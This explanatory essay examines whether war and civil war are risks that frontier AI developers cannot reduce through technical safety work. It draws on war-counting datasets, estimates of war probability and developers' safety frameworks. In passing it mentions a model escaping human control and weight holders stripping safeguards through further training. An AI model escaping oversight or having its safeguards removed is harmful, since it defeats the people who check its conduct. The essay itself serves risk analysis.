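# War and civil war as risks an AI developer cannot remove by its own safety work

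## The claim and the terms it uses

War and civil war are risks to the development of advanced artificial intelligence that the companies building it cannot remove by making their own systems safer. A company can test its models for dangerous abilities, train them to behave, watch how people use them and guard them against theft. None of this prevents a war between great powers or a civil war in the company's own country. Either event could halt the company's work, or let it continue with nobody able to check it.

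Put as an argument, the claim has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A great-power war or a civil war has a real chance of occurring while companies are building advanced AI.
2. Such a war would badly damage AI development, the oversight of it, or both.
3. A developer's technical safety work does not lower the chance of such a war.
4. The developer has no other lever that matters.
5. Therefore the developer faces a risk of serious damage about which it can do nothing important.

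The first three premises are enough for the modest conclusion that safety work alone does not remove the danger. The stronger conclusion, that the developer is more or less helpless, also needs premise 4, which is much easier to doubt because companies lobby governments, choose where to build and decide which military contracts to sign. Premise 3 covers only the chance of a war, not how much harm the war would do. Securing its models does not make a developer less likely to face a war, but it does make the models harder for an invading army or a rebel faction to steal.

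Premises 1 and 2 are in tension, and how much depends on what "war" means. If the word includes every border skirmish, wars are common, but few would affect AI. Limiting it to something like a world war makes the damage obvious but the chance much smaller. The argument works only if "war" keeps one meaning throughout.

### The developer and what it depends on

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. A general-purpose model is a single system that can write prose, program computers and answer questions on most subjects. To train one, engineers run a program that processes huge amounts of text and other data and adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve its output. Developers need compute, which is processing power supplied chiefly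 by specialised chips in data centres, both to train their models and to run them for customers.

Technical safety work is what a developer does to its own models and systems to prevent harm. Before a release, testers try to get the model to help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Further training teaches it to refuse such requests. After the release, staff and software monitor how customers use it. Security teams protect the weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. These measures act on the model or on the buildings and networks around it, so there is little reason to expect them to affect a quarrel over territory or a disputed succession.

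Oversight comes from people outside the engineering teams who can find faults or compel changes. A developer's board can dismiss its chief executive. Outside evaluators test models and report what they find, journalists publish what insiders tell them, and regulators and courts can order a company to act. Oversight needs both people who are good at finding faults and people with the power to compel changes, because a damning evaluation changes little if no one can make the developer act on it.

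Developers also depend on much that they do not own. They buy chips from a handful of manufacturers and draw electricity from grids that other firms run. Their employees need to get to work, and many need to cross borders. Data centres sit in known places, and military strikes hit some of them in 2026. Contracts and property rights have value only while courts enforce them, and building permits require a functioning government. Overseers have much the same needs, since inspectors rely on salaries, statutes and judges to do their work. An economist would call a war an exogenous shock, an event whose causes lie outside the system under study, which here is the developer and its models.

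### How researchers count wars

A great-power war is direct fighting between the armed forces of two or more of the most powerful states. A civil war is sustained armed conflict inside a state between its government and an organised group. To measure how often these wars happen, researchers need rules for which states are great powers and how many people must be killed for a conflict to count as a war.

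To count a conflict as a great power war, Levy (1994), in *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815*, required at least one great power on each side and an average of 1,000 battle deaths a year. The second condition excludes long conflicts with little fighting. Levy defines a great power as a state that has high military capability relative to other states, can use it beyond its own borders, plays a large part in international politics, and is recognized as a great power by other states. Recognition depends on the opinions of governments, so no formula can determine which states qualify. The Correlates of War project, which records wars since 1816, instead keeps a list of "major powers". Its *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024) describes a file with the day each power joined or left the group. Researchers can use these dates to identify wars that had a listed power on each side.

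Correlates of War also has a general definition of war, which Sarkees sets out in *The COW Typology of War* as sustained combat between organised armed forces, with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. The main alternative comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research group at Uppsala University in Sweden. UCDP records an armed conflict when there are at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year, and calls it a war if deaths reach 1,000. The two sets of rules can classify borderline cases differently.

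| | Correlates of War | UCDP |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths that make a war | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Counting period | Twelve months from the war's start date | Calendar year |
| Whose deaths | Combatants only, including deaths from wounds and from disease in the war theatre | Combatants, and civilians who die in the fighting |
| Parties to a civil war | National government and an organised group able to resist it effectively | Government and a group with an announced name, in dispute over government or territory |
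| When an outside state counts as a participant | Over 1,000 troops committed, or 100 battle deaths | Regular troops sent in active support |

Suppose two navies fight from December into January and 600 sailors die in each month. Correlates of War would count this as a war, while UCDP would record two consecutive years of minor conflict. Or suppose an exchange of missiles kills 200 soldiers and, in the cities around their bases, 900 civilians. UCDP would count this as a war, but Correlates of War would not. Small conflicts can be left out of the UCDP data entirely. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) gives the example of a government fighting two rebel groups, with 20 deaths in its clashes with each. UCDP records no conflict because it applies the 25-death minimum to each pair of opponents separately.

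The choice of threshold greatly changes the totals. UCDP counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* press release, and only 13 of them were wars. Raising the threshold from 25 deaths to 1,000 thus excludes four conflicts in five. Military Strategy Magazine's *How Sanguine Can We Be About Great Power War* objects that a conflict with 999 deaths is not a war under such a rule and so disappears from any study of whether war is declining. It can also be hard to tell which side of the threshold a conflict falls on. Sarkees reports that sources for a single war can differ by a factor of two or three, that governments have reasons to overstate or understate the figures, and that the project assumes three wounded for every death where only casualty totals survive. UCDP keeps a list of "unclear cases", which, according to its *Frequently Asked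 Questions*, probably meet its definition but lack information on one criterion.

All these rules count deaths, which is a more serious difficulty for the claim about AI. A naval blockade that stopped every shipment of advanced chips without killing anyone would not appear in UCDP's list of armed conflicts or Correlates of War's list of wars. The datasets therefore show fairly well how often wars occur, but they are a poor guide to how much a given war would disrupt a developer.

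### Proxy wars and violence without armies

Two kinds of case are borderline under these definitions. One is the proxy war, in which rival powers back opposite sides of someone else's conflict. If they send money and weapons to the parties in a civil war, UCDP lists them as supporters rather than warring parties. If one of them sends regular troops, UCDP counts it as a secondary warring party and reclassifies the conflict as an internationalised civil conflict. UCDP still does not class it as a conflict between states, because the original dispute is between a government and its rebels.

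Correlates of War classifies wars by which party does most of the fighting, measured by who causes the most deaths. A war can change category when an outside state takes over most of the fighting, or when a single act changes the kind of conflict it is. Sarkees's best-known example is Vietnam, which counts as a civil war from 1960, an internationalised civil war once the United States became involved in 1961, and an inter-state war from 1965, when American bombing of North Vietnam set two states against each other. Levy's rule would keep Vietnam off a list of great-power wars even after 1965, because North Vietnam was not a great power, regardless of who supplied its weapons.

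A definition that counts only direct wars may therefore miss a good part of the rivalry between great powers, which, as Military Strategy Magazine points out, can stay limited and play out through proxies. The narrow definition is still worth keeping because a proxy war on another continent leaves the rivals' own data centres and ministries standing. Such a war matters for AI mostly because of what it may lead to. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that such wars make fighting between great powers more likely, through escalation and alliance commitments among other routes. They put proxy wars and civil wars into one class, "non-great-power conflict". This class suits their question but is too broad for a frontier developer, because a civil war in the country where it has its offices would affect it directly.

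The other borderline case is widespread political violence without organised armies. In one year, crowds might burn public buildings, gunmen assassinate officials and police fire on demonstrators, leaving several thousand dead in a country with no rebel force. Correlates of War would not count this as a civil war, because it requires combat between organised forces on both sides. UCDP would not either, because it looks for a named group running a planned campaign and excludes spontaneous violence. It would count some of the deaths as one-sided violence, its separate category for deliberate attacks on civilians by a government or a formally organised group. If militias fought one another and the government stayed out, UCDP would record a non-state conflict, and Correlates of War would record an "intercommunal" war if there were more than 1,000 deaths.

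UCDP now has a further category for much of the rest. Svensson, Schaftenaar and Allansson (2022), in *Violent Political Protest*, introduced it for cases in which informally organised civilians challenge a state over government or territory and at least 25 casualties follow within a year. One of their examples is Syria in 2011, where protesters and security forces had been clashing for months before army officers deserted to the opposition. They date the start of the civil war from those desertions. Across their data for 1989 to 2019, however, violent protest often occurs alongside armed conflict but rarely because one has escalated into the other.

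A developer in the imagined country would have little reason to care whether the conflict is called a civil war. If judges stay at home and regulators fear for their lives, oversight suffers even if no rebel army has announced a name. Figures on how often civil wars occur, strictly defined, therefore probably understate the danger to oversight.

### Slower AI and less safe AI

The "or both" in premise 2 covers two different outcomes. In one, war stops or slows AI development because chips do not arrive, the power fails, or staff leave. In the other, development continues, perhaps faster, with fewer safeguards, because a government wants the systems at once and nobody is in a position to object. People often call war a threat to AI without saying which outcome they mean.

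People disagree about whether slower AI is bad at all. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) examines the question for superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability in practically every field. He distinguishes step risks from state risks. A step risk comes with a single transition, such as first switching on a superintelligent system. A state risk builds up for as long as the world remains in a vulnerable condition, as the cumulative chance of a large asteroid strike does. Delay reduces the step risk from AI because it gives researchers more time to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. But it also prolongs exposure to everything a well-aligned superintelligence might have prevented, and leaves more time for other dangerous technologies to arrive first. On this account, a year's delay is worthwhile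 if that year's alignment research lowers total risk by more than the extra year of exposure adds.

That calculation assumes the researchers spend the year on research. A war that slows AI by wrecking data centres or conscripting engineers may well slow safety research too, in which case the delay helps much less. McAleese himself lists war among the factors that could increase the risk from AI.

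For "less safe", Kempkey and colleagues suggest that conflict brings time pressure and shortages, which favour putting a system into use over checking it. In a long war, officials may also give AI systems jobs in intelligence and administration that depleted institutions can no longer staff, which would give a faulty system more power and leave fewer people watching it. They call this the most speculative part of their paper and decline to put numbers on it. They say much depends on how far safety measures reduce speed and capability, and on how strongly armed forces prefer weapons that behave predictably, since that preference would weaken the argument. They also make the whole argument conditional on highly capable AI reaching actors other than the great powers. A civil war in a country that hosts a frontier developer would largely meet that condition from the first day, because the models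 would already be inside the borders and it would be unclear who commands them.

One war could both slow AI development and make AI less safe, for instance by halting training for a year and then restarting it under military direction, but each outcome needs its own evidence. A destroyed chip factory shows that war can slow AI development, but not that anyone dropped a safety test. A government that suspends its AI rules in an emergency has made AI less safe without delaying it. Someone who would welcome slower development can therefore accept the evidence about factories and still deny premise 2, unless there is also good evidence that war weakens safeguards.

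## What it means for a risk to lie outside a developer's control

Premises 3 and 4 concern what a developer can do about a war. It might make the war less likely. It might reduce its exposure, meaning the chance that a war, once begun, reaches something the developer depends on. Or it might limit the consequences, so that a war that does reach it destroys less or takes less time to recover from. People use "mitigate" for all three, but an argument that a developer cannot mitigate the risk of war often shows only that it cannot make war less likely. Similarly, a farmer cannot make a drought less likely, but she can reduce her exposure by planting on irrigated land and limit the consequences by storing grain.

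The three combine by multiplication:

expected loss = chance of war × chance that the war reaches the developer × loss if it does

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of war over some period is 20%, that half of such wars would reach the developer, and that the developer would lose 100 units of whatever it values in a war that did. Its expected loss is 10 units. If the developer could not change the 20% but halved both the chance that a war reaches it and the amount it would then lose, its expected loss would fall to 2.5 units.

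In practice, a measure can lower one part of a risk and raise another. A data centre inside a military base is better guarded but more likely to be attacked. This sum also counts only the developer's own loss. A company that moved its servers and staff abroad before a civil war would reduce the risk to its research, but it would increase the danger to oversight by leaving behind the courts, regulators and journalists who used to check it.

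### Shocks, risk factors and structural risks

Whether a shock is exogenous depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A war over a disputed border is exogenous to an AI developer, but a historian of that border would treat the war as part of the system and try to explain it. People can sometimes predict or prepare for exogenous shocks. Earthquakes, for example, are exogenous to buildings, and engineers design buildings to withstand them.

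The term "risk factor" describes an event's effects, whereas "exogenous" describes its causes. The philosopher Toby Ord took the term from public health for his book *The Precipice* (2020), which deals with existential risk, the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential. Smoking makes several fatal diseases more likely without being one itself, and Ord thinks great-power war is related to existential catastrophe in a similar way. He measures a risk factor by how much the probability of existential catastrophe would fall if the factor went from its present level to its lowest achievable level. He guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not fight each other. He puts the total risk at about one in six, so by his estimates great-power war contributes more than one percentage point.

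Ord makes plain that this figure is a judgement, and it covers every route from war to catastrophe, including engineered pandemics. It may also overstate how much risk preventing a war would remove, because "if we knew" there would be no great-power war, we would also know that the century would probably be cooperative in other ways, which could lower the risk too.

The same measure applies to AI alone. If *p* is the chance of war, *w* is the chance of an AI catastrophe if there is a war, and *q* is the chance if there is not, the total risk of an AI catastrophe is *pw* + (1 − *p*)*q*. Without any chance of war it would be *q*, so war contributes *p*(*w* − *q*). For example, if *p* is 20%, *w* is 15% and *q* is 10%, the total risk is 11%, and war contributes one percentage point of it.

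If technical safety work halves the chance of catastrophe in both war and peace, war's contribution falls to half a point, even though war is as likely as before. This requires the safeguards to survive the war. If they work in peacetime but a wartime government removes them, *q* falls to 5% while *w* stays at 15%. Total risk still drops to 7%, but war now accounts for two points of it instead of one. So the better peacetime safety becomes, the more it matters whether the safeguards would last through a war.

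"Structural risk" is the hardest of the terms to define. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe introduced it to many readers in a 2019 article, *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They objected that sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse focuses attention on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused a system or the system that failed. A structural view also includes the conditions that pushed people towards dangerous choices, and how a technology can alter those conditions. For example, some historians have blamed railway timetables for hastening the First World War by rewarding whichever army mobilised first, an effect that did not require any train to malfunction or be misused.

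Two later definitions of structural risk can classify the same event differently. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, call a harm structural if it arises among several people, organisations or AI systems and changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reports a use of the term for risks that arise mainly through feedback loops and cascading failures, such as a small disruption that brings down a whole supply chain. If one careless factory manager caused that disruption, changing his behaviour would have prevented the collapse, so it would be structural in the sense Chin reports but not under DeepMind's definition.

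A border war that would have broken out even without AI is an exogenous shock to a developer and a risk factor for catastrophe, but it is not a structural risk from AI. A war that grew out of competition over AI might well be a structural risk. The distinction matters for the claim about developers because most writing on what AI companies cannot control is about the effects of AI, and only some of it applies to wars with other causes.

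### Where developers and researchers draw the line

Shah and colleagues come closest to stating which risks lie outside a developer's control. They divide the risks from AI into four areas: misuse, where a user sets out to do harm; misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent; mistakes, where it causes harm without knowing; and structural risks. Their paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering should make severe ones rare, and structural risks because they are "much harder for an AI developer to address" and often need new norms or institutions. They add that technical work still helps with structural risks, for instance because methods of training a model to any chosen target would give regulators a tool to use. But all four areas concern harm from AI, so none covers the kind of case at issue here,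 such as a war that cuts off a data centre's electricity.

Chin maps six catastrophic risks as chains from a hazard to a harm and asks where someone could intervene in each. For biological weapons, a developer can act "upstream" by limiting what its model can do, and others can act "downstream" by preparing for a pandemic. For geopolitical risk, the hazard is an international situation already made unstable by a race to develop AI, in which almost any event could set off a war. Chin therefore argues that the useful measures have more to do with managing relations between states than with how companies build or release AI. He concludes that many of the risks he studied "lie outside the control of model developers", and that attention to the upstream end is necessary but not enough. The war he maps begins with AI competition. If a developer has little influence even over that war, it presumably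 has less over one with older causes, though Chin does not draw this inference himself.

Others have set the problem aside by assumption. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, listed what a developer like Anthropic would need to accomplish for very powerful AI to go well. He stressed that this was a personal view, not a company commitment. He assumed that AI able to replace people in any remote job would probably arrive this decade, if it was possible at all, in a "business and policy and cultural context that's not wildly different from today". He called his assumptions plausible rather than certain, and it is hard to plan research without some such premise. But most of the plan relies on this one, and a great-power war would immediately make it false. Bowman gave high priority to staying close to the frontier of AI research, and warned that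 a developer could lose most of its chance to contribute if it failed to find enough compute. He also wrote that developers lack the expertise, authority and legitimacy to deal alone with the disruption that even beneficial AI might cause, for example in the labour market, and that they should support governments in doing so, which assumes a government able to respond.

Anthropic's published safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, contains no provision for war or the loss of a functioning government affecting the company. It mentions war only as a possible result of AI, in a threshold for models that could automate research so fast that they threaten "international security" or upset the global balance of power. The policy does distinguish between measures Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do and measures that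 would work only if the whole industry took them. For the latter, Anthropic looks mainly to outside bodies, ideally national regulators with harmonised rules. A civil war or a war between the regulating states could stop these bodies from functioning.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is likewise about what models can do, specifically "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm". Fortune (2025) gives as examples a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, one that assists hackers, and one that improves itself and escapes human control. In a May document on how its practices fit Californian and European law, OpenAI (2026) described the earlier framework as still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as Shah and colleagues describe it, starts by testing whether a model is capable of causing harm, and adds security and restrictions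 on use if it is. A procedure triggered by a model's test results has no obvious way to respond to a war that began for unrelated reasons. Leaving war to others is sensible if somebody is planning for it, but the frameworks do not establish that anybody is.

Developers can state explicitly which risks they exclude. Anthropic (2026) records on its page of policy updates that in May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a foreign state from the list of thieves its "ASL-3" security standard must protect against. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's stated reason was that this danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a widely shared trick for defeating the safeguards than from a theft by one of the few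 employees capable of it. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it removed the risk of mass persuasion and named the other rules and investigations that would deal with it. Because each company explained its exclusion or said where the risk would be handled instead, readers can dispute the decision, which they could not do if the company had left the risk out without comment.

### How other industries divide the risk of war

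Since 1967, a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, has exempted applicants for American nuclear reactor licences from having to include design features or other measures specifically to protect against attack by "an enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. The issue had arisen over a plant in Florida, within range of Cuba. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). It accepted that a civilian firm could hardly predict the form of an enemy attack or design against it, that Americans traditionally leave such defence to the military and share the cost, and that much of the relevant information was secret.

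The exemption leaves some security duties in place. Licensees must still keep guards and barriers able to resist a small force of trained saboteurs, and since 2009 designers of new reactors have had to assess the effects of a large airliner's impact. The operator has no duty to prepare for war as such, but ordinary safety work still reduces the consequences of an attack, since a thick containment building gives some protection whoever the attacker is. The armed forces, funded by taxpayers, are responsible for preventing wartime attacks. If they fail, people living near the plant bear much of the remaining loss, because the federal scheme for compensating victims of nuclear accidents excludes claims arising from an act of war.

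Insurers exclude war because it can destroy thousands of insured buildings in the same week. House fires happen more or less independently, so premiums from many policyholders can pay for a few losses. When a policy excludes war, the policyholder bears the loss unless it has bought separate war cover or a government pays.

An exclusion only works if people can tell what it excludes. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, and the American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, but its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action". In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck, holding that the exclusion did not extend to a cyberattack on a civilian software supplier, even if a government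 was behind it. The insurers settled in early 2024, before the state's supreme court could rule. The food company Mondelez had already settled a similar suit against Zurich. By then Lloyd's of London had told its underwriters to exclude state-backed cyberattacks from their cyber policies. For six years nobody could be sure who would bear Merck's loss, because the people who wrote the old war clause had not imagined such an attack. A developer that relied on a similar clause, or on an unwritten understanding that war is the government's business, could face the same uncertainty.

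Commercial contracts deal with war through force majeure clauses, which release a party from its obligations when an event beyond its control prevents it from meeting them. These clauses usually list war, blockade and government orders. A supplier released in this way owes no damages, so the customer bears the loss. The supplier usually has to show that the event prevented delivery and that there was no reasonable alternative. Higher costs are seldom enough. English courts take a similar approach when a contract lacks a suitable clause. After the Suez Canal closed in 1956, the House of Lords held that a seller of Sudanese groundnuts still had to ship them to Hamburg, round the Cape of Good Hope.

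Of the three models, the force majeure clause seems the best for thinking about a frontier developer. Such a clause treats war as something a company cannot prevent, so the test is what the company could reasonably have done about the effects. The nuclear rule and the insurance exclusion depend mostly on who the attacker is.

### Four cases

Suppose a missile hits a data centre in which a developer rents space, as has happened to data centres in the Gulf. The developer had no influence over the war, but it chose the site and could have spread its work over several. It could also have kept copies of its weights elsewhere to speed recovery, although each copy could also be stolen. If it did neither, the landlord would probably plead force majeure and the insurer would cite the war exclusion, leaving the developer with a loss it could have reduced.

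A developer may have some influence over whether a government seizes its model's weights, through lobbying and the terms of its public contracts, but it has little once officials arrive. Bowman's security target for early powerful systems was to withstand all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. That target addresses theft and offers no protection against the developer's own government with a valid order. Safety training doesn't limit the consequences much either, since Shah and colleagues note that anyone who has the weights can often remove a model's safeguards with further training. A seizure may not always be harmful. Officials acting under a law and answerable to a court may be exercising oversight, whereas a faction in a civil war plainly is not, and a developer might have to decide which of the two it was dealing with.

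A developer also has no control over a blockade that stops chip deliveries, and it can do little to reduce its exposure because so few companies make the chips it needs. It can hold a reserve, but chips go out of date, and a reserve large enough for a long blockade would be extremely expensive. The developer does control how it uses the compute it has left. It could put safety testing first, or cut testing to keep its products running. The blockade would slow AI development either way, but whether it also made AI less safe would depend partly on that choice.

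The hardest case is a rival state that attacks because of the developer's own progress, since the attack is then not an exogenous shock. Under DeepMind's test for structural risk, the question is whether a change in this one company's behaviour would have prevented the attack. If the rival feared a single company that was far ahead of the others, slowing down might have prevented it, and premise 4 is then false because the developer had some control over the war itself. One company's restraint would have changed little if the rival feared a whole country's AI industry. Premise 3 holds in both cases, because making a model safer is not the same as making it less threatening to a rival, and a model that reliably obeys its owner may frighten the owner's enemies more than one that does not.

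## How likely a great-power war is

Premise 1 holds only if there is a real chance of war while companies are building advanced AI. Researchers estimate that chance by projecting the rate of past wars forward, or by asking people who follow world politics for a probability. Estimates for the years before 2050 range from 10% to 49%, but they describe very different events, from a clash that kills 100 people to a war that kills ten million.

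### Projecting the historical rate

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller reports an average of about two great-power wars a century before the twentieth. That gives a hazard rate (the chance per year that an event occurs, if it has not occurred yet) of 2%. If the rate stays constant and wars occur independently of one another, then

chance of at least one war = 1 − e^(−rate × years)

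The term e^(−rate × years) is the chance of peace throughout the period. Over 5 years, rate × years is 0.1, so the chance of peace is 90.5% and the chance of war is 9.5%. Over 20 years, it is 0.4, so the chance of peace is 67% and the chance of war is 33%. Quadrupling the period less than quadruples the chance of war, because a future with wars in both year 3 and year 15 counts only once.

The answer also depends on which wars count. At least seven since 1815 seem to meet Levy's definition: the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870 among France, Austria and Prussia, the two world wars, and Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought each other. That is about 3.3 a century. Two a century seems to fit a shorter list of major wars. Someone who thinks the danger has fallen by four-fifths since 1945 would use 0.4 a century instead of two.

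| Wars per century | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | To 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2% | 4% | 8% | 26% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 18% | 33% | 77% |
| 3.3 | 15% | 28% | 48% | 91% |

Someone who expects developers to finish the important work in five years should expect a much lower risk of war before it is done than someone who expects it to take twenty, even if they agree about world politics.

### Whether war became rarer after 1945

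No two great powers have fought a war since the Korean armistice of 1953. If the chance of war were 2% a year, the probability of 73 peaceful years would be 23%, which is lucky but not very surprising. At 3.3% a year, it would be only 9%. Counting more wars raises the historical rate, but it also makes the recent peace harder to explain by luck.

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker makes the best-known argument that great-power war has become much less likely. He holds that most kinds of violence have declined over the centuries, and he attributes the lower risk of great-power war to trade, democracy, international organisations and a growing distaste for war. If he is right, a historical rate that includes the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries overstates today's risk.

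In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether the record of wars shows such a change. He took the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, kept their starting dates, and gave each one a size drawn at random from the actual sizes. He repeated this many times to produce simulated histories in which war has no tendency to become more or less dangerous. He counted a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which a quarter of them did. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. Yet 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as quiet as the later one. Clauset estimated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before it stood out from chance by the usual statistical standard. In an interview with the science magazine Nautilus,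 he gave a range of 100 to 140 years and added that a model with information on who fought, where and why might shorten it.

Clauset's test would need another century of data to detect a change, so it provides little evidence about whether one has already happened. Clauset accepts this and claims only that any change cannot have been dramatic. The test also covers wars between any two states, and counts the Iran–Iraq War the same way it would count a war between America and China. As Clauset notes, wars elsewhere could therefore have kept the total steady while great powers stopped fighting each other.

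Other statisticians do find a break. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) found shifts in the statistical pattern of battle deaths around 1910 and 1950, with others in the 1830s and around 1994. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) used a simpler method, measured the risk of dying in battle rather than the size of wars, and found some evidence of a decline from 1947. Neither result settles the matter for great powers. We would expect breaks around 1910 and 1950 if the world wars were an exceptional burst of violence and the world then returned to something like normal.

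Part of the disagreement is over whether to divide war deaths by world population. Pinker prefers deaths per head, which measure the danger to an ordinary person. Clauset objects that world population has grown so fast that dividing by it will nearly always produce a decline. He also says this method assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent.

Braumoeller instead divided the number of times two states fired on each other by the number of pairs with a serious prospect of fighting, such as neighbours or pairs that included a great power. On this measure the Cold War was more violent than any period since 1800 except the world wars, and the rate fell only around the Cold War's end. He also found no downward trend in the deadliness of wars. His early data are weak because the Correlates of War list includes only 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European,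 while an alternative list has 135. Europe was unusually calm after the Napoleonic Wars, so including the rest of the world might well show more early wars and hence a larger decline since. This matters less for great powers, most of which were on the list from the beginning.

Nuclear deterrence is probably the best reason to think the rate of war fell for great powers in particular. Two states that can destroy each other's cities have far more to lose from a war than France and Prussia had in 1870. Greg Cashman reports in his survey of research on the causes of war that most specialists think nuclear weapons vastly reduce the chance of war between two states that have them. But India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought a war in 1999, and nuclear states still get into crises and smaller clashes. Some Cold War crises ended well partly by luck. In 1962 Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a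 Soviet submarine off Cuba, refused to agree to launch a nuclear torpedo. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre, correctly judged that a report of incoming American missiles was false.

The other explanations look weaker for this purpose. Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated that growing trade between America and China had cut the chance of conflict between them by 27%, which would lower a 2% hazard rate only to about 1.5%. Democracies very rarely fight one another, but neither China nor Russia is a democracy. Deterrence, unlike trade and democracy, makes war rarer by making it more terrible, so the expected death toll could rise even as the hazard rate falls.

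### Combining the two views

In 2022 Stephen Clare, a researcher who studied great-power war for the charity Founders Pledge, combined the two positions in one calculation. He supposed that the annual chance of a great-power war was either still 2% or 80% lower, at 0.4%. Before accounting for how long the peace had lasted, he gave the higher rate a 65% probability and the lower rate 35%. The chance of the 77 years that had passed without such a war was 21% at the higher rate and 73% at the lower. Updating with Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of the hypothesis that made the evidence more likely, gives 35% for the higher rate and 65% for the lower. The chance of war over the following 77 years is 79% at the higher rate and 27% at the lower, and weighting these by the updated probabilities gives about 45%.

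Changing the probability Clare initially gives the constant rate does not change the result much. Starting at 80% gives 55%, and starting at 40% gives 35%. Including the Korean War matters more. Clare describes it as the last war in which great powers fought each other, but he starts his 77 years in 1945, which leaves it out. With the war included, the same method gives about 65%. However, deterrence arguably took hold only in the 1950s, when both superpowers had large arsenals, and starting the count in 1953 brings the result back to about 46%.

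The shorter periods matter more for AI. Clare's original weights imply about a 5% chance of war over 5 years and a 17% chance over 20, roughly half what the constant rate gives.

In a later profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Clare put the chance of direct conflict between great powers before 2050 at 30–40%, and of a conflict that could reasonably be called a third world war at 10%. His earlier model gives only about 21% for the same years. He reached the higher estimate by judgement, after also considering other people's forecasts, the record of near misses and the disputes now dividing the great powers.

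### Why nobody can say how large a war would be

Wars vary so much in size that the probability of one breaking out is a poor guide to how many people it will kill. In the Correlates of War data, half the wars between states since 1823 caused fewer than 7,900 battle deaths, while the Second World War caused 16.6 million. Clauset finds that the sizes of wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths fit a power law, in which the chance that a war reaches size *x* is proportional to *x*^(−0.53). Each tenfold increase in size therefore multiplies the chance by about 0.3. A war that has killed 10,000 soldiers has about a 30% chance of reaching 100,000 deaths, and one that has killed 100,000 has the same chance of reaching a million.

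Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. With an exponent this small, it has no finite average, so the mean size of past wars does not settle on a fixed value as more wars are recorded. Clauset imagines a queue of Americans whose heights follow a power law but have the same average as today. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along the queue could pass thousands of tiny people and conclude that giants no longer existed. A few decades without a large war could similarly lead researchers to conclude that such wars no longer happen.

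Escalation may explain the pattern. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tracked battle deaths year by year in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. It found that most large wars became large by escalating, rather than by starting with intense fighting or lasting unusually long. Each further year of war carries about a 10% risk that the fighting will become twice as deadly and a 1% risk that it will become ten times as deadly or more. Very large civil wars tend to subside, but wars between states seem as likely to keep growing as to shrink, whatever their size. The evidence on wars between states is thin because the yearly data include only 22 of them. To reproduce the historical sizes of these wars, Clauset and colleagues had to use the escalation pattern of civil wars, start each war 20 times larger and let it escalate twice as often. Their model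 shows that escalation could produce wars as large as those in the record, but it does not show that escalation was the cause.

Estimates of the worst cases are also based on power laws. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War, or about 11% over 20 years. Clare's estimate for a war at least that bad this century is lower, on the order of 10%, because he gives most weight to the hypothesis that the risk has fallen.

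Clare's estimate of about a 1% chance of a war that kills everyone is the most disputed of his figures. He started from Braumoeller's power law, which gives any one war at least a 3 in 10,000 chance of reaching eight billion battle deaths. He doubled that chance, partly because civilians die too, and multiplied it by the number of wars he expected before 2100. He expected about 38 if wars continue to break out every two years, or 8 if the world has become more peaceful, in which case he also halved the chance of escalation. Weighting these two cases gave him about 1%.

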